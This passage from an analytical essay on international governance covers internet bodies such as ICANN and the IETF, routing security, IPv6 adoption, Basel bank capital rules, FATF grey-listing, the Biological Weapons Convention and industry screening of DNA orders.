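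The split had little practical effect because the treaty left out names and addresses and still let network operators make their own arrangements. Governments resumed the argument at an ITU conference in Doha in November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that a group of African countries proposed changing how the agency reviews the treaty. Other proposals would have reopened negotiations or ended the reviews. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how governments had resolved the matter.

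### The 2016 transfer

American oversight became harder to defend in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the United States spied on internet traffic. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand over its role, and it ruled out any plan to replace it with another government or an intergovernmental body. It asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a proposal. By ICANN's count, this took 800 hours of meetings and more than 32,000 emails. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016. An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers now performs the IANA functions, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016).

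Once the Commerce Department no longer oversaw ICANN, participants wanted another check on its board. They created the Empowered Community, which consists of the three supporting organisations, the government committee and a committee representing ordinary users. It can veto budgets, approve changes to the bylaws and remove directors, as *The IANA Stewardship Transition* explains. Anyone harmed by a breach of the bylaws can also take ICANN to an independent panel, whose rulings are now binding.

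The IETF and the regional address registries have a stronger check on ICANN. It performs the IANA functions for them under agreements that they can end, so they could hire another organisation instead. The threat is believable because the work is mostly careful record-keeping, which others could do.

Internet users noticed no difference after the transfer. This suggests that the system did not need the Commerce Department's approval to run smoothly, although the department had rarely interfered.

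### The UN's twenty-year review

The UN had discussed the same question at its World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005. Some governments wanted control over names and addresses but got only the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to everyone, and a promise of "enhanced cooperation" among governments. Governments have disputed the meaning of that phrase ever since.

The General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the summit in December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) repeats that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and makes the forum permanent. Previously, governments had to renew the forum's mandate every few years. According to Digital Watch, governments adopted the document by consensus, despite tension between supporters of the multi-stakeholder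 model and defenders of state sovereignty, and set the next review for 2035.

The review did not resolve what enhanced cooperation means or how to fund the forum, though it asked the Secretary-General for a funding proposal. Participants at an expert meeting in April 2026 expected the UN's regular budget to cover only part of the forum's costs, with most of the money still coming from voluntary contributions (Internet Governance Forum, 2026). ICANN has since promised the forum $1 million, according to CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum*. This leaves the forum partly dependent on an organisation whose work it discusses.

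Governments on either side conceded little by making the forum permanent, because it does not negotiate or make binding decisions. It mainly gives people who have no seat in other bodies a place to be heard.

### Did voluntary standards work?

The share of people using the internet rose from just over 15 percent in 2005 to 74 percent in 2025, according to the General Assembly's document. Common protocols made this growth possible, but cheap phones and investment in networks probably contributed more. Still, only 23 percent of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 94 percent in high-income ones, and neither the IETF nor ICANN has the money or the mandate to change that.

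In the 1980s, official standards bodies developed Open Systems Interconnection, a rival to the internet's protocols. European governments backed it, and from 1990 the United States required federal agencies to buy products that supported it. It lost anyway, largely because the internet's protocols already worked, were freely available, and let new users join a network that others were already using.

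The winning protocols also had official help. The US Defense Department paid for their development and required every computer on its research network, the ARPANET, to switch to them on 1 January 1983. Voluntary adoption then spread from there. Nobody today can order the whole internet to change, so later changes have been much slower, especially those that mostly benefit people other than the ones who must make them.

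### Routing security

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. The protocol does not verify these announcements, so a network can announce another network's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for that network. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread to networks abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

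The remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses signs a record stating which network may announce it, and other networks check announcements against the signed records and reject those that don't match. APNIC, the registry that distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes both steps in *Securing Indonesia’s Internet* (2025).

Signing protects a network's addresses only if other networks check the signed details. An operator that checks them does the work mostly to protect other people's addresses, and may lose genuine traffic if someone else has signed the wrong details. Each operator is therefore tempted to leave the checking to others, much like the countries around the polluted sea.

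Signing has nevertheless spread without a treaty. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that signed records confirmed 60.3 percent of routes using the older type of internet address in February 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. Another 37.7 percent had no signed record, and 2 percent conflicted with one. A different count, in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), reached 67.4 percent in June.

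Changes in incentives explain much of this. The regional registries made signing cheap and simple, and some service providers began to require it. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) cites those requirements and education among the reasons for the growth. According to Kentik, China was the largest part of the internet without signed routes, then signed the vast majority of its routes within weeks. A few state-owned companies carry most Chinese traffic, so a handful of decisions was probably enough. Elsewhere, *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart) found that adoption was uneven and that some important address holders faced significant barriers.

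The percentages also overstate how secure routing has become, because they count signed routes rather than the networks that check them. The signed records confirm only where a route begins, so an attacker can still forge the rest of the path. A newer type of record addresses part of that problem, but only about 0.5 percent of networks had published one by early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

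Routing security is a partial exception to the prediction that voluntary bodies fail when members must spend money or effort to protect others. The exception is small because signing takes little of either and benefits the signer, and progress this far has taken about fifteen years.

### The move to IPv6

IPv4, the original internet protocol, is still widely used but allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. Engineers designed its successor, IPv6, in the 1990s with more addresses than anyone could use. However, a device that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. Early adopters therefore had to run both protocols, even though they could reach almost nobody over IPv6. A company could instead stay on IPv4 and share one address among many customers or buy more from someone with a surplus.

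Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4* reports that the share of Google's users reaching its services over IPv6 briefly hit 50 percent on 28 March 2026, 28 years after the protocol was designed. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) treats this as proof that the protocol is mature. Other measures are lower. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, averages several sources and gets 43 percent.

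The engineer Randy Bush objected that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching videos. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, Bush (2026) pointed to a large exchange in Seattle where IPv6 made up only about 10 percent of traffic. One exchange is weak evidence, as he partly admitted, and video companies often send their traffic to internet providers without using a public exchange. But he is right that a figure for Google's users does not describe the whole internet.

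The differences between countries are more informative than the average:

| Country | Share using IPv6 in 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | 73% |
| India | 72% |
| Saudi Arabia | 65% |
| Italy | 17% |
| Spain | 10% |
| Egypt | 4% |

India's mobile networks connected hundreds of millions of people after unused IPv4 addresses had begun to run out, so the networks needed IPv6 to serve their own customers. Operators that already had enough IPv4 addresses could wait. Need does not explain every case, since Egypt has a large population but very little IPv6, and France adopted IPv6 despite having plenty of IPv4 addresses. Still, the pattern mostly fits Ostrom's point that people act sooner when they get part of the benefit themselves.

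The internet kept working despite the slow change because the workarounds were good enough. A transition that takes three decades would be riskier if the problem had a deadline.

### Crime and content

The technical bodies mostly stay out of questions about what people do online. ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating content. Its contracts require registries and registrars to act against domains used for phishing or malicious software, but it has no police powers. Investigators need to search computers, seize evidence and extradite suspects, which only states can authorise. One country that shelters criminals can put people everywhere at risk, which makes cybercrime partly a weakest-link problem.

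Governments have therefore turned to treaties. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires members to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, and to preserve and share electronic evidence quickly. About eighty countries have joined, including the United States. Russia refused to join because it objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government.

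Russia then led the campaign for a UN convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Seventy-one states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. It will take effect after forty ratifications, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office. In April 2026, Viet Nam became only the third state to ratify it, according to Việt Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States did not sign in Hanoi and said it was still reviewing the text, The Record reported.

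Human rights groups object that the UN convention lets governments share evidence on a wide range of serious crimes while leaving most safeguards to national law. A repressive government could use it to pursue critics abroad. Supporters reply that the convention lets countries refuse such requests, and that many developing countries did not help write the Budapest Convention.

Governments agree even less about what content to forbid. Both conventions cover sexual images of children, which almost every government wants to suppress. A separate protocol to the Budapest Convention covers racist material, but the United States has not joined it because its constitution protects much of that speech. Choosing a better forum cannot resolve such disagreements.

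### Who has power, and who can check it

Critics of the multi-stakeholder model say that its openness mainly benefits large companies and rich countries. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list, but following a standard for years takes time, good English and often money for travel. Equipment makers and internet companies pay many of the regular participants. Resnick, for example, worked for the chip maker Qualcomm. The General Assembly acknowledges in its document that financial and technical constraints keep many developing countries from participating fully.

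Defenders reply that a good technical objection counts whoever makes it, and that companies have to be involved because they will build the product. This is a reasonable answer for choosing a data format. It is weaker at ICANN, where decisions can be worth a great deal of money and most of the budget comes from fees paid by registries and registrars. These companies have more reason to attend every meeting than the millions of people who buy domain names from them.

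ICANN's accountability is also hard to judge. The Empowered Community can use its strongest powers only if several groups with different interests agree, so a board that upsets just one of them is unlikely to face those powers. In a defence published by the Internet Governance Project, a research group, people who helped prepare the 2016 reforms say the new structure has worked as intended in both ordinary and exceptional conditions. They know the system well but are assessing their own work.

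ICANN remained subject to American law after the transfer. It is a California corporation, so American courts can hear cases against it and American sanctions apply to it. Americans who had won damages against Iran, Syria and North Korea tried to seize those countries' domains, and an appeals court rejected the attempt in 2016. The US government still limits the price of .com names through a separate agreement with Verisign, the company that runs the domain.

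Defenders point out that ICANN has to be under some country's law, and that it has not acted as an arm of American policy. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to cut off Russia's domains. American law has also made ICANN more accountable. In 2020 the non-profit Internet Society was trying to sell the registry for .org, which many charities use, to a private equity firm for over $1 billion. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, urged ICANN to refuse consent, and ICANN refused two weeks later. Giving ICANN the legal immunity of an international organisation would protect it from American courts but also remove that kind of check.

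## Financial regulators' networks

Governments have relied on regulators' networks rather than treaties to deal with bank failures that spread across borders and with criminals who send money through whichever country checks least. Both problems are hard tests of Slaughter's claim that agreements between regulators are self-enforcing, because a bank that must hold more capital or check its customers more carefully has higher costs than a foreign rival under looser rules.

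### How a Basel standard becomes law

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision began in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed while still owing money to banks abroad. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors. According to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*, the 45 members come from 28 jurisdictions and oversee more than 90 percent of the world's banking assets. China, India, Brazil and most other large emerging economies joined only in 2009.

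Experts from the member agencies draft each of the Basel Committee's standards. The committee publishes the draft for comment and discusses it with supervisors from non-member countries. Once the members agree, the committee asks the heads of their central banks and supervisory agencies to endorse major decisions. It expects members to adopt standards fully and on time, but under its charter adoption depends on the members' own commitments.

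National lawmakers can therefore change a standard. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies write regulations after a further round of public comment. In the European Union, the European Parliament and national governments pass a law. Since 2012 the committee has reviewed how members apply its standards and published the departures it finds, which NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50* describes as an effective way to promote adoption. In 2014 the reviewers gave the EU's capital rules the second-lowest of four grades. The EU still kept some of the provisions they criticised, including lower capital requirements for loans to small businesses.

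### A capital rule in numbers

A bank's capital is mainly money from its shareholders, which it does not have to repay. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The committee's first capital standard, the 1988 Basel Accord, set a minimum with a simple formula:

capital required = loan × risk weight × 8 percent

| Loan of 100 to | Risk weight in 1988 | Capital required |
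|---|---|---|
| A company | 100% | 8 |
| A homebuyer, secured on the home | 50% | 4 |
| A bank in an OECD country | 20% | 1.6 |
| The government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 |

A bank that lends 100 to a company can fund 92 of it with borrowed money but must fund the other 8 with capital. If the company repays only 95, the bank's capital falls to 3, but its depositors are still safe.

If the bank's shareholders expect a return of 12 percent and its depositors 2 percent, funding the company loan costs 0.96 + 1.84, or 2.80 a year. A foreign bank that needs only 4 of capital pays 2.40 and can offer the company a cheaper loan. The real gap is smaller, because shareholders accept a lower return from a safer bank. Even so, each government is tempted to be a little more lenient than the others, although all of them suffer if a large bank fails.

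Japanese banks had such an advantage in the 1980s, when they held little capital and were quickly winning business abroad. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard, which foreign banks might have had to meet to operate in New York and London. Japan then accepted a common rule, after securing the right for its banks to count part of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital. The threat of losing access to two big markets worked much like the ozone treaty's trade ban.

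### From the 1988 accord to Basel III

The accord brought countries' rules closer together. The average capital ratio of large banks in the member countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted the standard. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, since American law also became stricter after a wave of bank failures. In Japan, much of the capital that came from unrealised gains disappeared when share prices fell.

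The rule also had loopholes. It gave loans to all companies the same risk weight, so banks had a reason to sell their safest loans and keep the riskier ones. Banks needed no capital to back a promise to lend for up to a year, and they used such promises to support separate companies that held mortgage securities off the banks' books. In 2004 the committee agreed on a more detailed standard, Basel II, which let large banks estimate risks with their own models.

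In mid-2007, the British mortgage lender Northern Rock received permission to use its own models. Its capital requirement fell, and it announced a higher dividend weeks before depositors queued to withdraw their money. Lehman Brothers reported a core capital ratio of about 11 percent, far above the minimum, shortly before it failed in September 2008. Basel II was too new to have caused the crisis, and American banks had barely begun to use it. But the committee had no binding standard for how much cash banks should keep available, and no authority over the insurers and funds that had taken on many of the banks' risks.

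Basel III, agreed in 2010, dealt with several of these weaknesses. For a company loan of 100 at full risk weight, a bank must now hold 10.5 of capital, including a buffer. At least 7 of that 10.5 must be ordinary shareholders' money, up from a minimum of 2. The standard also limits a bank's total borrowing and requires it to hold assets it can quickly sell for cash. Large international banks' ratio of shareholders' money to risk-weighted assets rose from about 7 percent in 2011 to about 13 percent in 2023.

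Countries have been slowest to adopt the final part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, which limits how far a bank can use its own models to reduce its capital requirement. It was due in 2022. China and Japan applied it to their largest banks in 2024. The EU followed in 2025 but postponed the rules on trading until 2027, and Britain postponed the whole package until 2027. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. After the banks campaigned fiercely against it, the regulators suggested an increase of about 9 percent, but at the start of 2026 they had still not adopted a final rule. European and British officials cited the American delay as a reason for their own.

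Two bank failures in March 2023 suggest that fuller adoption of Basel III would help but would not prevent every crisis. The United States had exempted banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank from parts of the standard, including its main liquidity rule. Credit Suisse comfortably met its capital requirements but still needed a rescue when customers lost confidence.

### How a country gets on the grey list

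The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can put stronger pressure on governments. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income. Its forty recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. They require governments to criminalize these activities and to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Finance ministries and police take part alongside regulators, but FATF is still not based on a treaty.

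Fewer than forty countries are full members. Most of the rest belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same standards, which brings the network to 205 jurisdictions.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how FATF evaluates a country. A team of about five experts, volunteered by their countries, studies the country's laws and then visits for about ten working days. The team includes specialists in law, finance and policing. It spends at least 27 weeks preparing its report and discussing it with the government before FATF's members meet to agree on the final text.

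FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list if the country commits to fixing them. Its black list is for high-risk countries that have not made enough progress. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar. In October 2026 it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that Vietnam stayed on the list and received a warning about slow reform.

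### How banks turn a listing into a cost

The grey list does not prohibit any transaction, but it influences banks because they have to judge which customers are risky, and their regulators can fine them for getting it wrong. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion over money-laundering and sanctions breaches. Many banks enter FATF's lists into their compliance software, which then subjects payments from a listed country to more checks. If business there earns little, a bank may decide the checks are not worth the expense and close the accounts of local banks that depend on it for payments abroad.

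In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, the political scientist Julia Morse (2019) argues that the threat of losing access to capital leads governments to change their laws, a process she calls market enforcement. Local banks, which would normally resist stricter regulation, lobby for it so that their country can leave the list.

The evidence on legislation is strong. In a talk on her later book, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009 and more than 100 did about six years later. Within 60 months, almost all listed countries had adopted such a law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. None of the countries that FATF later listed had one in 2009, so they did not start with an advantage. However, they had an unusually direct reason to act, since passing the law was often a condition for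 leaving the list. Countries that relied heavily on cross-border banking acted fastest, as we would expect if fear of financial losses drove them.

The size of those losses is less certain. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 for the International Monetary Fund. They used a machine-learning method to choose which other influences, such as interest rates and economic growth, to control for. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that is about $1.9 billion in a quarter. Inflows recovered after the initial fall, so this figure does not represent a permanent loss.

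In a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui estimated a much smaller effect. Using data from 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, they found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million for the same country. They also compared flows just before and after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because local banks had to rebuild relationships with foreign ones.

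Some tests have found no clear loss. Morse estimated that cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell by about 15 percent, but missing data left only ten listed countries in her sample. Expanding the analysis from 656 to 2,680 quarterly observations reduces the estimated effect to almost nothing. Banks also consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so a FATF listing may add little to what they know.

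The loss is probably real for some countries and small for many others. This may not matter much for changing laws, because a finance minister who believes that listing will be expensive has a reason to avoid it, whatever the average loss is.

### Did money laundering fall?

Nobody knows whether money laundering has fallen, because there are no reliable figures for how much takes place. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96 percent of states are at least largely compliant with FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Banks' compliance looks much worse. Leaked HSBC files showed that Swiss bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers exposed banks and law firms that routinely broke the rules. In field experiments, researchers posing as risky customers found that banks often failed to screen them properly,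 and wealthy countries were among the worst performers.

The UN's crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That estimate is old and very rough, but even if the true share were several times higher, authorities would still be seizing only a small part of the money. Morse puts the annual cost of compliance at $31 billion to $32 billion for American and Canadian financial institutions alone.

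The evidence on terrorism is slightly better. Morse finds fewer and less deadly attacks after countries adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing, but she warns that the same governments may have been strengthening their police and intelligence services at the time. FATF has responded to the gap between law and practice by placing more emphasis on whether a country's system works in the evaluation round that began in late 2025. Effectiveness is harder to fake than a new law, but it is also harder to measure.

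### Virtual assets and the travel rule

Cryptocurrencies and other virtual assets show how quickly a network can respond to a new technology. FATF extended its standards to them in 2018 and added detailed rules in June 2019, without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. Under the most important of these, the travel rule, an exchange that transfers a customer's virtual assets to a customer of another exchange must include identifying information about both people, as banks already do for ordinary transfers. The rule works only if both exchanges follow it.

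FATF surveys governments on their progress each year (FATF 2026). In 2026, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question, or 83 percent, had passed travel-rule legislation. The share rose from 73 percent in 2025 partly because fewer jurisdictions answered, and the number with a law rose only from 85 to 91. Those 91 make up 44 percent of FATF's network, although another 21 jurisdictions ban virtual-asset businesses altogether.

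Enforcement is further behind. Of the 91, 55 had not yet issued findings or taken any other supervisory action over the travel rule. FATF's assessments of compliance with its wider standard on virtual assets are less favorable than the survey. Of 149 jurisdictions, one was fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, and 97 partly compliant or worse.

Some exchanges register in the countries with the weakest rules and use their lower compliance costs to undercut regulated competitors. FATF describes firms that advise customers in other countries to hide their location, and firms that pose as ordinary retail customers to trade through licensed exchanges. These individual cases do not show how much business has moved, but some of the sums are large. A financial conglomerate based in Cambodia laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million that North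 Korean hackers had stolen. After an outside issuer froze more than $29 million of the group's digital currency, the group launched its own currency and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

Users can also avoid exchanges by sending assets directly between digital wallets they control themselves. The travel rule does not apply to these transfers because no intermediary business collects names. Software that lets people trade or lend without a conventional company raises a similar difficulty. Only four jurisdictions require such services to obtain a licence, and two have issued one.

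About a third of jurisdictions with licensing rules now require some exchanges based abroad to obtain a licence if they serve local customers. Regulators can enforce this by removing an exchange's app from online stores or cutting the exchange off from local banks. The requirement is a sensible response to firms that relocate, because a firm can move its headquarters more easily than it can give up customers in a large market.

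### Do networks work when costs are unequal?

*Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), by the international lawyer Pierre-Hugues Verdier, challenged Slaughter's optimistic view of networks. Verdier argued that regulators answer to politicians and industries at home, which makes them reluctant to accept a rule that burdens their own country more than others. When a rule burdens countries unequally, a network has no good way to compensate the losers or stop them from defecting. Powerful states may then settle the matter by pressure.

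Good evidence supports Slaughter's view where burdens are light and benefits mutual. More than 120 securities regulators have joined a common agreement to share evidence about fraud. But Verdier better explains the history of bank capital rules. The 1988 accord needed American and British pressure, and the latest standard stalled when American banks objected to its cost. He may have been too pessimistic about what networks can do after a crisis, since banks hold far more capital than they did in 2008. But governments had their own reasons to want stricter rules then, because they had just paid for the bailouts.

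FATF complicates the argument because it got countries to change their laws when they had little interest in doing so. But it did this through a penalty imposed by banks in the largest financial centres rather than through trust among officials. This is consistent with the prediction that a voluntary network cannot obtain large sacrifices unless something changes the payoffs. The penalty was also more effective at changing legislation, which evaluators can easily read, than at changing what banks do.

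Another objection is that most countries had no part in writing these rules. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that countries outside the committee widely adopt its standards. These countries can choose which parts to use, but FATF gives outsiders much less choice, and Morse calls its arrangement "a very unequal system". Al Jarani, in the Yale Law & Policy Review, accuses FATF's rich members of imposing a failed model on countries that cannot afford either to adopt it or to be blacklisted. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) find that wealth and size explain most of the variation in compliance, probably because a small country has to pay for much of the same legal and supervisory machinery as a large one. When foreign banks withdraw from a country, poor people there may find it harder to receive money from relatives abroad.

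FATF's defenders can reply that laundering is partly a weakest-link problem, so exempting small countries would give criminals somewhere to launder money. FATF has also grey-listed its own members, such as Turkey and South Africa. That defence would be more convincing if FATF treated its most powerful member the same way. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating on making companies disclose their true owners, but FATF never put it on the grey list. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

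## The ban on biological weapons and the screening of DNA orders

Banks check their customers because regulators can fine them if they don't, but in most of the world, companies that make DNA to order check theirs only because they have agreed among themselves to do so. Their checks help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans a whole class of weapons. A disease released in one country could spread to all the others, so this is a weakest-link problem, which should require near-universal membership and verification. Nearly every country has joined the BWC, but it has no verification system and no inspectors.

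### What the convention bans

The convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. Article III forbids members to transfer any of these to anyone. Article IV obliges each government to take any necessary measures to stop people under its authority from making or acquiring them. The convention has 188 member states, according to the legal scholar Ayelet Berman in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026).

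The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The definition covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes those made from synthetic DNA, as members have confirmed at their review conferences. This wording has kept the treaty up to date for fifty years without amendments. But relying on purpose makes compliance hard to check, because an inspector who finds a tank of bacteria still has to work out what the owner intends to do with it.

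### Why it has no inspectors

Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium and check whether 8 kilograms are missing. There is no comparable quantity for biological agents, because a few cells can grow into a large batch within days, and an operator can destroy it just as quickly. Vaccine makers and breweries also use much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need.

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain were therefore willing to sign a treaty they could not verify, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory in any case.

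The drafters let members complain to the UN Security Council instead of creating an inspectorate, but a permanent member can veto an investigation there. Russia made the first complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the Council refused to investigate. Members have also exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks since 1987, but in most years fewer than half sent one. The convention's support office has about four staff.

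### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and violated it from the start. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The network and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people at their height. Former Soviet scientists have said that many of their colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections might have corrected.

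In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak but had no right to send inspectors. Proof came much later, after a senior scientist at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then plotted where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

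In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. American officials still accuse Russia of having a biological weapons programme, which it denies.

The convention could not detect a violation on this scale for well over a decade, and it did little to restrain a government that wanted the weapons. It may have had more effect on other governments. Few countries are known to have pursued biological weapons since 1975, and no government now openly defends having them. But most governments probably never wanted them, so it is hard to know how much the convention contributed.

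### The collapse of the inspection protocol

After the Soviet revelations, members spent six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections. Under the chairman's 2001 draft, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to check those declarations, and faced investigations at short notice if another member suspected a breach. An international organisation would have run the system, as one already did for chemical weapons.

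The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the other members suspended the meeting for a year. The members have not come close to agreeing on an inspection system since.

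The American argument was partly right, since inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme and biological work is easier to hide. But the protocol's supporters expected visits to make cheating riskier and to give honest governments a way to clear themselves, and they never promised certainty. Such visits would have made it hard to sustain a programme with tens of thousands of employees. China, Iran and others had also objected to parts of the draft, so it might have failed even without American opposition.

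Inspections of governments would not have dealt with every danger. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

### The working group in late 2026

Members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, national laws, scientific advice and help with peaceful research. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that also works on biological security.

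Negotiators had made progress on a body to follow scientific developments, mainly on how often it would report. They remained divided over transfer controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse transfers that could help someone build a weapon. The Nuclear Suppliers Group provoked much the same dispute, but this one is harder to avoid because the convention's members decide by consensus.

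When the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The scientific body looks more achievable. It would help governments understand new risks but would not let anyone check what a member is doing.

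Some experts want the group to address a wider range of threats. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks that involve AI. That is reasonable in principle, but a longer agenda gives governments more to disagree about.

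### How companies screen DNA orders

Laboratories in medicine and agriculture routinely send a DNA sequence to a company as a computer file and receive the DNA by post. But scientists have rebuilt viruses such as polio from synthetic DNA, so a supplier could unknowingly help someone make a weapon.

Companies that screen check both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an employee reviews any match. The company then confirms that the customer works for a genuine laboratory, university or business, checks sanctions lists for the customer's name, and may ask what the DNA is for. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it can refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

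Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on a common screening procedure. Berman reports that it now has 36 members, with about 80 percent of the world market. They include GenScript, a large company headquartered in China, which screens orders although Chinese law does not require it to. Only companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote. The consortium relies on peer pressure and members' concern for their reputations, and it has no authority over companies that don't join.

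Two other organisations help spread screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a non-profit in Geneva that NTI helped create. It develops screening standards and offers free software, the Common Mechanism, for companies that cannot afford to build their own. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard in 2024 that includes checks on sequences and customers. Compliance is voluntary, but governments that lack their own experts often copy ISO standards into law.

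Export controls also create some pressure to screen orders. Through the Australia Group, 42 governments agree on lists of pathogens and genetic material that need an export licence. The group works much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A company in a member country has to know what it is exporting, so in practice it has to screen foreign orders. The lists do not cover sales within a country. Singapore, which is not a member, follows the lists for exports, but its domestic law lists only natural pathogens.

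### Why one supplier matters

Screening that covers 80 percent of the market provides less than 80 percent of the possible protection, because a buyer turned away by careful companies needs to find only one that does not screen orders. The resulting harm could reach every country, including those where all companies screen. Nobody has a reliable count of the suppliers outside the consortium.

Those suppliers also make it more expensive to be careful. Suppose screening costs a company $100,000 a year in software and staff. That is 0.1 percent of sales for a firm with $100 million in revenue but 5 percent for a firm with $2 million. A small company that skips the checks can charge less, which tempts its competitors to skip them too. As the price of DNA falls, screening becomes a larger share of the cost of each order.

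The threat of lawsuits does little to change this. A victim would have to trace the DNA back to its supplier, and courts hesitate to blame a company for a crime that someone else chose to commit. Damages from an epidemic would also far exceed anything a small firm could pay.

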